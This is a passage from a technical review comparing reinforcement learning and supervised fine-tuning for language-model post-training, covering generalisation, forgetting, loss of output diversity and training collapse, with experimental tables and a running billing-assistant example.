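Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, found a much larger gap on a different task. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters to judge computer programs without running them. Given two to five programs, the model has to name the only one that passes every test. Both methods sampled fresh traces and made the same number of updates. Averaged over four test sets, GRPO scored 44%, 65% and 81% at the three sizes, and RAFT scored about 12.6 points lower at each size. The smallest RAFT model scored 32.3%, compared with 32.1% for random guessing. At the two larger sizes, RAFT's reward stopped rising during training and even fell. These results are for the best of several RAFT versions they tried.

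Lucky guesses may explain why failures mattered so much more here, though Venkatkrishna and colleagues did not test this. A numerical answer to a mathematics problem is hard to guess, but when a third of blind guesses pass, many accepted traces contain no useful reasoning. Both RAFT and GRPO make those lucky guesses more likely, but GRPO also makes unlucky guesses less likely. Because lucky and unlucky guesses look alike, GRPO's updates largely cancel. A billing total is hard to guess, as in the mathematics case, while a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a customer qualifies for a refund, is easy to guess, as in the programming case.

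Two results qualify the finding. When every wrong program passed at least 70% of the tests, making the right one hard to identify, the 14-billion-parameter models scored 66.8% with GRPO and 65.2% with RAFT. Failed traces could also help without fresh sampling. At the same model size, DPO on a stored set of good and bad traces came within 6.7 points of GRPO and scored well above RAFT. DPO collapsed at 1.5 billion parameters, where the model gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time.

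### Training on one rule and testing on another

A model can do well on problems like those in its training set and fail when the rules change slightly. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that reads text and images. In its card game, the model combines the numbers on four cards into a formula that equals 24. In its navigation task, the model follows written directions through real streets by recognising landmarks.

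Each task's rules changed between training and testing. In the card task, jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the commands changed from compass directions to "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the current rule, so a model could adapt by following it. SFT and RL started from the same checkpoint, which had already been through some SFT, and used the same amount of compute.

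| Test under the changed rule | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The figures are the percentages of games solved and navigation steps taken correctly. Testing the models in new surroundings had a similar effect. After training on routes in New York, the RL model improved from 16.7% to 77.8% on routes in other cities, while the SFT model fell to 11.1%.

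Even with equal computing, the methods differed in two large ways. SFT trained the model on ready-made answers with little or no working, whereas RL trained it on text it had written itself. The RL model could also revise an answer after a checking program identified its errors, and much of RL's benefit depended on this. In the text version of the card game, RL raised the score under changed rules by only 0.5 points with one attempt per problem, compared with 6.0 points with ten.

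Chu and colleagues also found that RL needed SFT first. Without it, the model wrote long, rambling responses that the checker could not extract an answer from, so the model earned no reward. But RL could not fix a checkpoint that too much SFT had already overfit to the training rule.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure of SFT and looked for its cause. They used the same card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their SFT model learned the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", and scored zero when the prompt replaced these with numbers or letters.

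The researchers suspected that the model could solve the puzzle but was ignoring the instructions. To check, they built a version of the test that asked for numbers but accepted only the old words, and the Qwen model scored 93% on it. Every training prompt had contained the same instructions, so training did not require the model to use them. The researchers tried varying the instructions during training, for instance by picking four random words as the commands for each example. They also tried adding worked reasoning to the targets.

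| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Sokoban, original | Sokoban, arbitrary symbols as commands | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, jack to king as 11 to 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91% | 84% | 9% | 7% | 1% |
| SFT on reasoning | 100% | 22% | 28% | 86% | 26% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 100% | 40% | 89% | 29% |
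| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 55% | 10% | 80% | 22% |

The two remedies, varied prompts and reasoning, fixed different problems. Varied prompts made the Sokoban model follow new commands but did not help it solve harder puzzles. In the card game, where the changed rule also made the sums harder, nearly all the improvement came from the reasoning. With both remedies, SFT beat RL in every column, although on a Llama model RL kept a clear lead when the game used five cards, 37% to 23%.

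This is strong evidence against the claim that SFT can only memorise, but weaker evidence that SFT is the better method. The reasoning traces came from Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on each task, so the SFT model learned from the successes of an RL-trained model. They list results with varied prompts only for SFT, though RL might also have benefited from varied prompts. RL also worked poorly on the Llama model, which solved just 43% of the original Sokoban puzzles.

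The frozen-prompt problem could easily affect the phone company. If every training conversation uses the $60 and $40 plans, SFT may teach the model those two prices and leave it unable to handle different ones. The company can avoid this with little effort by replaying each complaint with different prices and dates, since its script can compute the new totals.

### Expert solutions in the model's own words

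SFT on text from elsewhere might also fail because the text is so unlike what the model would write. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, kept the content of an expert's solution and changed the wording to suit the model. The distribution they aim for is

$$p_C(y\mid x)\;\propto\; p(y\mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[y\in C]$$

Here $p$ is the model before fine-tuning and $C$ is the set of traces equivalent to the expert's. In mathematics, a trace counts as equivalent if it uses the expert's information and reaches the right answer. Of all the distributions that produce only such traces, this one is closest to $p$, as measured by KL divergence. If $C$ contained every correct trace, rejection sampling would draw from this distribution. But rejection sampling finds no correct traces on problems the model almost never solves, which are the problems Karan and colleagues wanted to reach.

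Their procedure builds each new trace in blocks of 32 tokens. For every block, the model continues the trace with the expert's solution in view, then makes ten attempts to improve what it has so far. An attempt works as follows:

1. The program cuts the trace at a random point and discards everything after the cut.
2. The model, shown the question and the expert's solution, writes a new ending in its own words.
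3. The program compares how probable the old and new versions would be if the model had never seen the expert's solution, and corrects for how easily the model could have rewritten each one into the other.
4. If the new version comes out ahead, the program keeps it. Otherwise it keeps it with a probability that depends on how far behind it is.

This procedure is called Metropolis–Hastings sampling. Occasionally accepting a worse version keeps the process from getting stuck, and with enough attempts the traces follow the intended distribution.

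One experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 8,230 of the harder problems from a standard mathematics collection. The model scored 31.5% on similar problems before training. SFT on the original expert solutions lowered this score to 24.3%, while SFT on rewritten versions of those solutions raised it to 49.5%. GRPO reached 45.7% on the same problems. Running GRPO after SFT on the rewritten solutions gave the best result, 54.5%.

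The GRPO run used only the final answers, so it had less information than SFT. UFT, an RL method that also used the expert solutions, reached 47.0%, 2.5 points behind SFT. That gap is uncertain because Karan and colleagues tuned the settings for SFT but used the defaults for RL. They also report a much bigger lead for SFT over GRPO on MATH-500, 58.2% to 31.3%. GRPO's score there is odd because MATH-500 comes from the same collection as the hard problems, on which GRPO scored 45.7%, and includes easier ones. The format of the models' answers may have affected the grading.

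The effect varied between subjects. On chemistry questions, SFT scored 61.8% with the original solutions, 61.3% with a single rewrite, and 66.0% with the full procedure, which adds repeated selection. On medical questions, a single rewrite (45.7%) and the full procedure (45.8%) scored barely above the original text (44.8%). The wording also had to suit the model being trained. A Qwen model trained on solutions rewritten for a different model, Olmo, did worse than all the alternatives.

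### As many traces for SFT as for RL

A fixed SFT set often contains one trace per problem, while RL trains on many. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked how much of RL's advantage comes from this difference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B only on mathematics problems, then evaluated it on five mathematics tests and twelve tests of other reasoning, including science, planning and multilingual tasks. GRPO, with eight rollouts per problem, raised the average score from 42.7 to 50.9 on the mathematics tests and from 33.8 to 43.8 on the others.

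For SFT, the researchers used traces from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model, and from the model that GRPO had just produced. They sampled up to 128 traces per problem from each model and kept one correct trace if they found any, which gave 15,607 traces from Qwen3-14B and 14,512 from the RL-trained model. SFT on either set did about as well as RL in mathematics but worse in general reasoning, especially with Qwen3-14B's traces. A mixture of 70% RL-trained model traces and 30% Qwen3-14B traces did better than either source alone.

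Hou and colleagues then changed the number of traces to match successive parts of the RL run.

| SFT set | Traces | Matched to RL on | General reasoning after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct trace per problem | 15,607 | Problems | Clearly below RL |
| One correct trace per problem that RL solved at least once | About 10,000 | Solvable problems | Better than the larger set above |
| As many correct traces per problem as RL found | About 39,000 | Correct rollouts | Slightly below RL |
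| The same, plus about 98,000 wrong traces | About 138,000 | All rollouts | Equal to RL or better |
| The same number, 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B | About 138,000 | All rollouts | Better than RL |

Mathematics scores stayed high throughout. In the second row, removing a third of the traces surprisingly helped. Sampling up to 128 times finds solutions to problems that eight attempts usually miss. If the success rate is 1%, for example, the chance of at least one success is 8% with eight attempts and 72% with 128. Hou and colleagues suggest that imitating solutions to problems this hard for the model may harm its general reasoning.

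Even more strangely, SFT improved in the fourth row, where more than two-thirds of its targets ended in a wrong answer. The researchers think such traces may still contain sound steps. Training on more traces also takes more computing, but a separate experiment that controlled for computing supported the same conclusion about the size of the set.

The best SFT data came mostly from a model that RL had already trained. To repeat the result, a developer would have to run RL, which already produces a good model, then sample a second large set of traces from that model and train a fresh copy of the original on them. The experiment shows that the SFT loss doesn't prevent generalisation, since SFT gave poor results with one trace per problem but matched RL with more and better data. It doesn't show that SFT could have found those solutions on its own. Testing whether SFT can replace RL from the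 start requires traces from the model under training, sampled again as it improves. Xiong and colleagues ran that experiment with RAFT but tested the results only on mathematics.

Some of the difference in general reasoning may also come from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the original model scored 9.2 and the model fine-tuned on one Qwen3-14B trace per problem scored 1.1. Random guessing would score higher than 1.1, so the fine-tuned model must often have failed to give an answer in the expected form. RL raised the score to 45.7, and better formatting could account for part of that rise.

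*RASFT* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined an expert's solution to each problem with correct traces from the model being trained, without needing an RL-trained model. The expert's solution got less weight the more often the model solved the problem by itself. Trained on 10,000 problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 27.7% on six mathematics tests. It averaged 25.1% when its own traces were left out and 25.5% when the expert's weight was fixed. SFT on the expert solutions alone gave 13.5%, though that run also lacked some other changes to the loss.

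### Common and rare ways to solve a problem

Hou and colleagues suggest that more traces help because they cover more of the rare solution methods. They had another model, Qwen3-32B, label the methods in each trace and found 138, most of them rare. They then built sets with one, two, four and eight traces per problem. Larger sets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used rare methods more often, and successfully, on MMLU-Pro. Part of the increase in coverage comes from how they defined it. They counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times, and any method reaches a fixed threshold more easily in a set eight times as large.

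They also prove a theorem about a much simpler model, with a single layer and one large training update. Each question has $K$ correct methods, and each method has its own cue in the prompt. The SFT data for a question contain one common method and many rare ones. In the test, the prompt contains the cue for only one method, and only that method gives the right answer. Under these assumptions:

- After RL, the model's error on any mixture of methods is at most of order $1/K^3$.
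- After SFT, the same holds for methods that make up at least $1/\log K$ of the training solutions to their question.
- After SFT, the model is right at most half the time on methods that make up $1/K$ or less.

With 1,000 methods, the two thresholds are about 14% and 0.1%. Because the shares for a question add up to 100%, at most six methods can reach the higher threshold. The theorem gives no guarantee for methods whose shares fall between the two.

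RL has an unrealistic advantage in this theorem. Its update uses the exact average reward over all $K$ methods, so it learns them all equally well, whereas a real model has to produce a method in some rollout before RL can reinforce it. The theorem also applies only loosely to larger SFT sets, because its thresholds depend on a method's share of the solutions, not on how many times it appears. Going from one trace per problem to eight helps a little, since a single trace leaves every other method for that problem with a share of zero. But if the source model uses a method once in a thousand solutions, sampling more from that model won't raise the method's long-run share. Adding traces from a second model that uses different methods more often can, which is consistent with the finding that mixing in a small proportion of Qwen3-14B's traces helped.

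### When the model almost never succeeds

RL needs to find a success by sampling, which seriously limits it when problems are few and hard. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 1,000 difficult mathematics problems, each with a long solution by DeepSeek-R1. That is far closer to the number of confirmed complaints a company would have than the hundreds of thousands of problems available to Xiong and colleagues.

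Neither standard method raised the model's average on competition problems, which was 24.6% before training. It was 24.5% after GRPO, even though Deng and colleagues filtered out problems whose rollouts all succeeded or all failed. SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lowered the average to 16.6%. SFT on shorter outlines of the same solutions lowered it to 16.3%, and RL afterwards raised it only to 17.4%.

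Their alternative rewards the model for one step at a time. They split each solution into its numbered steps, show the model the problem and the steps so far, and ask for the next one. The model can reason freely first, and that reasoning doesn't affect the reward. A program then compares the model's step with the expert's and computes

$$R=\frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the amount of text the two steps have in common, in matching stretches, and $T$ is their combined length. Identical steps get 1 and steps with nothing in common get 0. GRPO uses these rewards in place of the final-answer verdict. Even if no rollout would have solved the problem, some steps come closer to the expert's than others, so the model has something to learn from.

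This raised the average to 27.6%, and ordinary RL afterwards raised it to 28.3%. Comparing whole solutions instead of individual steps gave 25.9%. The improvement is modest, and the reward is crude. If the expert's step in the billing case is "subtract the $10 credit", then "add the $10 credit" gets a reward of 0.78, even though it is the mistake the customer complained about. A company that used the method for billing would do better to compare the amounts than the words.

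Deng and colleagues also applied the method to software repair, splitting 5,000 verified traces from a stronger model into 134,000 steps. Their model fixed 14.8% of the problems in a standard test when told which files to edit. An existing model, made by SFT from the same base model, fixed 8.4%. The two were trained on different sets of traces, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

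These experiments had mixed results on whether SFT is good preparation for RL. Chu and colleagues could not start RL without it. Deng and colleagues got worse results with it than with RL alone, and Karan and colleagues got their best results by doing both. The outcome seems to depend on the condition of the model after SFT. SFT was good preparation when it taught a usable answer format or used text close to the model's own, but bad preparation when the model had overfitted to a narrow rule or had struggled to imitate long solutions by a much stronger model.

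### What one confirmed verdict costs

Training costs can differ widely between methods even when the number of updates is the same. In the program-judging experiment, one training step at 14 billion parameters cost $37.0 with GRPO, $12.9 with RAFT, and $7.1 with DPO, including the cost of creating DPO's stored traces. RAFT's lower cost was not an advantage there, because its reward had stopped rising and further steps would have added little. DPO cost about a fifth as much as GRPO, but its accuracy was 6.7 points lower.

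Rewriting expert solutions also takes a lot of compute. Karan and colleagues estimate the number of tokens for one solution as $nT^2/4B$, where $n$ is the number of attempts per block, $T$ the length of the trace and $B$ the length of a block. With their settings and the maximum trace length of 1,856 tokens, the estimate is about 269,000 tokens, equivalent to 145 complete traces. The developer does this rewriting once, before training, and can reduce the number of tokens by using longer blocks.

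The billing script can grade any number of these traces. If no script exists and a person must judge every trace, the company has to collect one judgment for each sampled trace counted in the table below. It might be able to collect four or eight per complaint, but not 128.

| Experiment | Method | Traces sampled per confirmed answer | Traces used in training | Other text or models needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
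| Xiong and colleagues | RAFT | 4 each time the problem comes up | The successes among the 4 | None |
| Xiong and colleagues | GRPO | 4 each time the problem comes up | All 4, unless they all get the same verdict | None |
| Hou and colleagues | GRPO | 8 | All 8, unless they all get the same verdict | None |
| Hou and colleagues | SFT, one trace per problem | Up to 128 | 1 | A stronger or RL-trained model |
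| Hou and colleagues | SFT, matched on all rollouts | At least 8 | 8, on average about 2 right and 6 wrong | A stronger or RL-trained model |
| Karan and colleagues | SFT on rewritten solutions | The equivalent of up to 145 | 1 | An expert solution |

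## Forgetting, loss of variety and collapse

Most of the experiments so far measured how much a model improved at the task it trained on. An update that teaches the phone company's assistant to work out bills correctly can still cause other problems. The assistant may get worse at explaining roaming charges, which researchers call forgetting. It may lose variety, relying on a single method for working out bills and failing whenever that method fails. Or its accuracy may collapse partway through training. People call all three problems instability, but they have different causes. Fresh sampling helps a great deal with forgetting but does not prevent the other two.

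### Old skills after training on a new one

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, factual knowledge and programming. A higher learning rate tends to increase both learning and forgetting, so they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs. As the new skill improved, scores on the unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly flat with GRPO but fell with SFT. In mathematics, even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop. SFT on chemistry showed the same trade-off at 7 and 14 billion parameters.

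Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern on other tasks. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following instructions, answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, or combining given numbers into a target number. The SFT traces came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, as well as on mathematics and two safety tests. The table gives the changes in percentage points, and a negative loss means a slight improvement.

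| Model and training task | SFT, gain on the task | SFT, loss elsewhere | GRPO, gain on the task | GRPO, loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
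| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT on the arithmetic puzzles also made the Llama model worse at ordinary conversation. Before this training, a judge preferred its chat replies to GPT-4's in 41.6% of comparisons. That figure was 0.0% after SFT and 42.0% after RL on the same puzzles.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a larger model on mathematics helps with anything else. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems, either by GRPO or by SFT on correct traces from Qwen3-32B. Each figure below is an average over four tests.

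| | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Some of the loss in the last row probably comes from the form of the model's answers. On a test of spotting made-up facts, which mostly calls for a yes or no, the SFT model's score fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. Blind guessing would score higher, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. It also carried habits from the mathematics traces into tasks where they didn't belong. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, its response was full of words like "Wait" and "Alternatively".

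In all three comparisons, SFT used another model's text while RL used the model's own. The results are therefore strong evidence that distillation is risky, but not yet much evidence about rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

### How far the model has to move

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model, and that on-policy training moves it less. They measure distance by KL divergence. For a starting model $p$ and a new distribution $q$ over traces, it is

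$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Many different policies would get every bill right. Let $S$ be the set of successful traces and $p(S)$ the starting model's success rate. For any $q$ that produces only successes, the divergence splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\log p(S)$$

The second part is the same for every such policy. The first is zero only if $q$ produces the model's own successes in their original proportions, as rejection sampling does. At a success rate of 25%, the closest such policy is 2 bits away. A policy that always wrote one particular correct trace, which the original model wrote once in a thousand attempts, would be 10 bits away. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, policy-gradient training ends at the closest policy that always succeeds. The proof assumes a convenient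 geometry that neural networks don't generally have.

To test the idea, they built a toy task in which a small network classifies digits as even or odd. Any even digit counts as a correct label for an even one, so there are many right answers, as there are with traces. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing that the network had learned earlier. When they computed the closest set of always-correct labels and ran SFT on those, the network forgot less than it did under RL. Swapping $p$ and $q$ in the formula changes the KL divergence. Across hundreds of runs of the toy task, a curve based on the version above accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting, and one based on the swapped version accounted for 96%. The size of the weight changes accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, the swapped version accounted for 71% of the variation.

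Other studies have found a weaker link. Chen and colleagues, who also used the swapped version, report a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, which would explain only about a quarter of the variation. One of their Qwen models moved three times as far after SFT on the larger model's knowledge answers as after SFT on its own (9.2 against 3.0), yet lost slightly less performance on other tasks (11.9 points against 14.0). *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes two runs that drifted almost exactly the same distance by another measure. Ordinary SFT kept 83% of the old performance, while on-policy distillation kept 95%. In on-policy distillation, the model writes the text and a stronger model supplies the preferred probability of each token. Distance is a useful warning sign, but the source of the training text seems to matter separately.

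### SFT on the model's own traces

Unlike SFT on a teacher's text, RL trains on fresh samples from the model itself and uses failures as well as successes. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately on the chemistry task. They compared GRPO with a version that gave successes a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 0, which is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with new traces at every step. This version retained old skills about as well as GRPO. A loss that used failures but trained only on text from other models behaved like ordinary SFT. The protection against forgetting therefore comes from fresh sampling, and a developer can get it without training on failures.

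SFT on a model's own correct traces does not always prevent forgetting if the traces are sampled only once, before training. Chen and colleagues tested this with up to five traces per question. After two passes over the knowledge questions, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when trained on the 70-billion-parameter model's traces and only 0.3 with GRPO.

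The distance explanation doesn't easily account for this, because no training target is closer to the model than its own successful traces. The likely reason is that training twice on a few traces per question at a high learning rate teaches the model those particular traces instead of the distribution they came from. The measured divergence is consistent with this, at 39.3 for SFT on the model's own traces and 4.1 for GRPO.

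Chen and colleagues then sampled new traces at the start of each pass. On two Qwen models and two tasks, SFT on these traces matched or beat the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's text, with mild or no forgetting. SFT on traces saved from an RL run caused only slightly more forgetting than RL. For the phone company, resampling between passes therefore matters more than choosing between GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

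### When RL forgets

Training on one new task is an easier test than most products would face. A company may want to fix how its model handles bills this month and refunds the next. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model that reads images on five tasks in turn, from medical questions to financial charts. They chose recent datasets, which the model was less likely to have seen before. Accuracy right after training on each task averaged 59.3% with GRPO and 62.8% with SFT. After all five tasks, the averages were 48.5% and 40.3%. No training followed the last task, so the whole drop comes from the four earlier ones, which lost an average of about 14 points with GRPO and 28 with SFT. RL still forgot less than SFT, but a loss of 14 points would be a serious problem in a product.

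During RL, a model can also get worse at the problems it is training on. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, tracked the success rate on each test problem through a run. With Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, the success rate on each problem peaked, on average, 28.2 points above where it started. By the end of the run, it had fallen an average of 17.5 points from that peak, so the model had lost most of its gains.

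Shen and colleagues traced part of this to the order of the data. As a model improves under RL, some problems become so easy that every rollout succeeds, and GRPO stops training on them. Other problems take their place, and the style of the model's solutions changes. To test whether this order matters, they saved the better-than-average traces from several RL runs and used them for SFT, once in their original order and once shuffled. Models trained on the original order forgot more in all six settings and finished with lower accuracy in four. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 53.2% on programming problems after training on the ordered traces and 57.0% after training on the shuffled ones.

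Fresh sampling keeps the model close to its earlier behavior on unrelated tasks, but it also makes the training data drift, and earlier successes fade as they drop out of the data.

### How successes crowd out other successes

There are at least two sound ways to reach the $40 bill. The assistant can charge half a month of each plan, or it can average the two plan prices, and then subtract the credit. Say it uses half-months successfully in 20% of its attempts and averaging successfully in 5%, and fails in the other 75%. In the simplest model of a policy, each approach has its own adjustable score, and a higher score means a higher probability. The policy gradient for the score of approach $i$ is then

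$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s_i}=p_i\,(r_i-J)$$

where $p_i$ is its probability, $r_i$ its reward and $J$ the overall success rate, here 0.25. Half-months get a push of $0.20\times0.75=0.15$ and averaging gets $0.05\times0.75\approx0.04$. The two are equally correct, but the commoner one gets four times the push, so its lead grows. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves a related result: correct traces that were likelier to begin with are reinforced more often, and more strongly.

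Chance makes this worse. About 44% of sets of 16 rollouts include no example of the averaging method. In those sets, raising the probability of half-months lowers the probability of averaging.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning initially pushes the model in the same direction. If the developer trained to convergence on a very large number of accepted traces, the model would keep the original four-to-one ratio. With only four accepted traces, though, there is a 41% chance that none of them uses averaging. If none did, a model that fitted them exactly would never use averaging on this question again. If the model fitted four accepted traces exactly each round, the chance that two successful traces use different methods would fall by an average of a quarter per round, from 32% to 24% to 18%. Real models change more gradually and learn from other questions too, but the loss still doesn't reverse,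 because a method that no longer appears in the samples can't earn a reward.

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, prove that RL without a KL penalty ends up on a single strategy even when several are equally good. Their proof covers REINFORCE and GRPO in a setting with a fixed set of strategies. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports severe narrowing in practice, in a model trained with RL to propose research ideas and rewarded for how well each idea worked when carried out. Two common, simple ideas accounted for 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 after 68 rounds.

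Repeated SFT has produced similar results. In *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025), a single model repeatedly fine-tuned on generated answers stopped improving after one round and then got worse as its answers became more alike.

### Accuracy over many attempts

Researchers often detect lost variety with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, this is $1-(1-p)^k$. Average accuracy on one attempt can rise while pass@k falls, as in this example with two problems:

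| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 40% | 80% |
| Success rate on problem B | 2% | 0.2% |
| Average accuracy on one attempt | 21% | 40% |
| Average pass@64 | 86% | 56% |

Problem A was already certain to be solved within 64 attempts, so doubling its success rate adds nothing to pass@64. All the change comes from problem B. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that this saturation sets in early. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the estimated chance of a success in 256 attempts is already almost exactly 100%. Yet from the first pass over the data, standard RL makes most of its updates on problems with at least one success.

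SFT has the same effect. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned small models on worked mathematics solutions for ten epochs. Single-attempt accuracy kept rising, while pass@32 peaked early and then fell. By the end, the models put most of their probability on one line of reasoning per question.

The effect of RL on variety depends on the task and on the training that came before. Shen and colleagues saw pass@64 fall below the starting model's level in mathematics and programming but rise on logic puzzles, where the model could solve little at first and found new solutions through RL. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows several versions of a model through their training stages. In one version, SFT removed most of the variety in meaning, and RL then restored a little on most tasks. In another, more variety remained until RL, which removed 37% of the original amount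 on grade-school word problems. A version trained by RL alone typically kept 94%. Variety of wording held steady or rose while variety of meaning fell, so a developer who only counts distinct phrases could miss the loss.

Pass@64 matters for the phone company's next round of training, even though a customer sees only one answer, because both methods need at least one success among their samples to learn from a hard question. Shen and colleagues observed this problem on puzzles in which letters stand for digits. As the model lost solutions it had once found, the share of problems that produced both successes and failures soon fell to zero, and learning largely stopped within 150 steps.

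### Pushing down failures

Training on successes causes most of the loss of variety. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes the fall in entropy mainly to tokens with a positive advantage, which fits the steeper fall that Xiong and colleagues saw in RAFT++, which trains only on successes. Training on failures carries a different risk because, unlike raising the probability of a good trace, lowering the probability of a bad one does not specify what the model should produce instead.

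Suppose that at step 4 the assistant adds the credit with probability 0.50, ignores it with probability 0.40 and subtracts it with probability 0.10. The customer's complaint leads to one update against adding. Under the simple scoring model above, the update lowers the score for adding and raises every other score in proportion to that option's current probability. With a step size of 1, the result is:

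| What the assistant does with the credit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adds it | 50% | 30% |
| Ignores it | 40% | 59% |
| Subtracts it | 10% | 11% |

Nearly all the freed probability goes to a different mistake. Fresh rollouts correct this, because the assistant soon ignores the credit in one of them and that fails too. Training on a stored complaint doesn't correct it, and the probability keeps moving to whatever else the model finds likely. With a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, some of that can be nonsense. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training was unstable when they simply raised the likelihood of stored successes and lowered that of stored failures, so they switched to a loss that compares the two. Le Roux and colleagues propose tapered weights, which address the same problem.

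Even recent rollouts can be slightly off-policy. Some wait in a queue while the model changes. Developers also tend to generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and compute the updates with another. Because of rounding, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. A difference of 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, would compound to a factor of about 150 over 5,000 tokens. Developers can limit this error by using the probability that the sampling program recorded and then clipping the ratio.

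Large updates alone can make training collapse. Shen and colleagues trained the same mathematics model at learning rates from 0.0000006 to 0.000006, and standard GRPO collapsed at the two tested rates that were 0.000003 or higher. Their explanation is that large updates make earlier solutions too unlikely to reappear in a limited number of samples.

### Remedies and their measured effects

A KL penalty lowers the reward as the model moves away from a reference model, usually its starting point. It is the most obvious remedy for forgetting, but the results are mixed. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, models trained with RL forgot little even without the penalty. Chen and colleagues found that removing it made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. In the five-task sequence, the penalty reduced forgetting from about 14 points per earlier task to 8,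 but it slowed new learning. At other model sizes, it did not consistently improve final accuracy.

Luo and colleagues explain that the penalty falls short because it measures movement only on the current task's prompts. A model can stay close to its earlier behavior on billing questions while drifting on roaming questions. Dang and colleagues prove that a penalty preserves the starting proportions among good strategies but can't restore variety the model has already lost. In Shen and colleagues' runs, the penalty also didn't reliably prevent collapse at high learning rates.

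Clipping and related adjustments act on entropy more directly. Developers can loosen the upper clipping limit, which helped RAFT++, or leave out tokens that the model already predicts with confidence. In *UloRL* (2025), leaving those tokens out of successful traces turned a steady fall in entropy into a rise in three models. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, only delays the fall, according to work summarised in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025). More entropy doesn't always improve accuracy, and *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that the relation between the two varied from task to task.

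Of these remedies, replay has the best results. Shen and colleagues stored successful rollouts and, at each step of GRPO, added an SFT loss, weighted at 0.1, on a few of them. They favoured problems with low success rates and avoided repeating the same problem too soon. In effect, they ran RL and rejection-sampling fine-tuning at the same time.

| Model and task | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, with replay | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, with replay |
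|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 34.4% | 41.3% | 68.8% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3B, mathematics | 19.7% | 19.9% | 42.7% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3B, programming | 60.5% | 59.6% | 69.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, logic puzzles | 93.4% | 96.6% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
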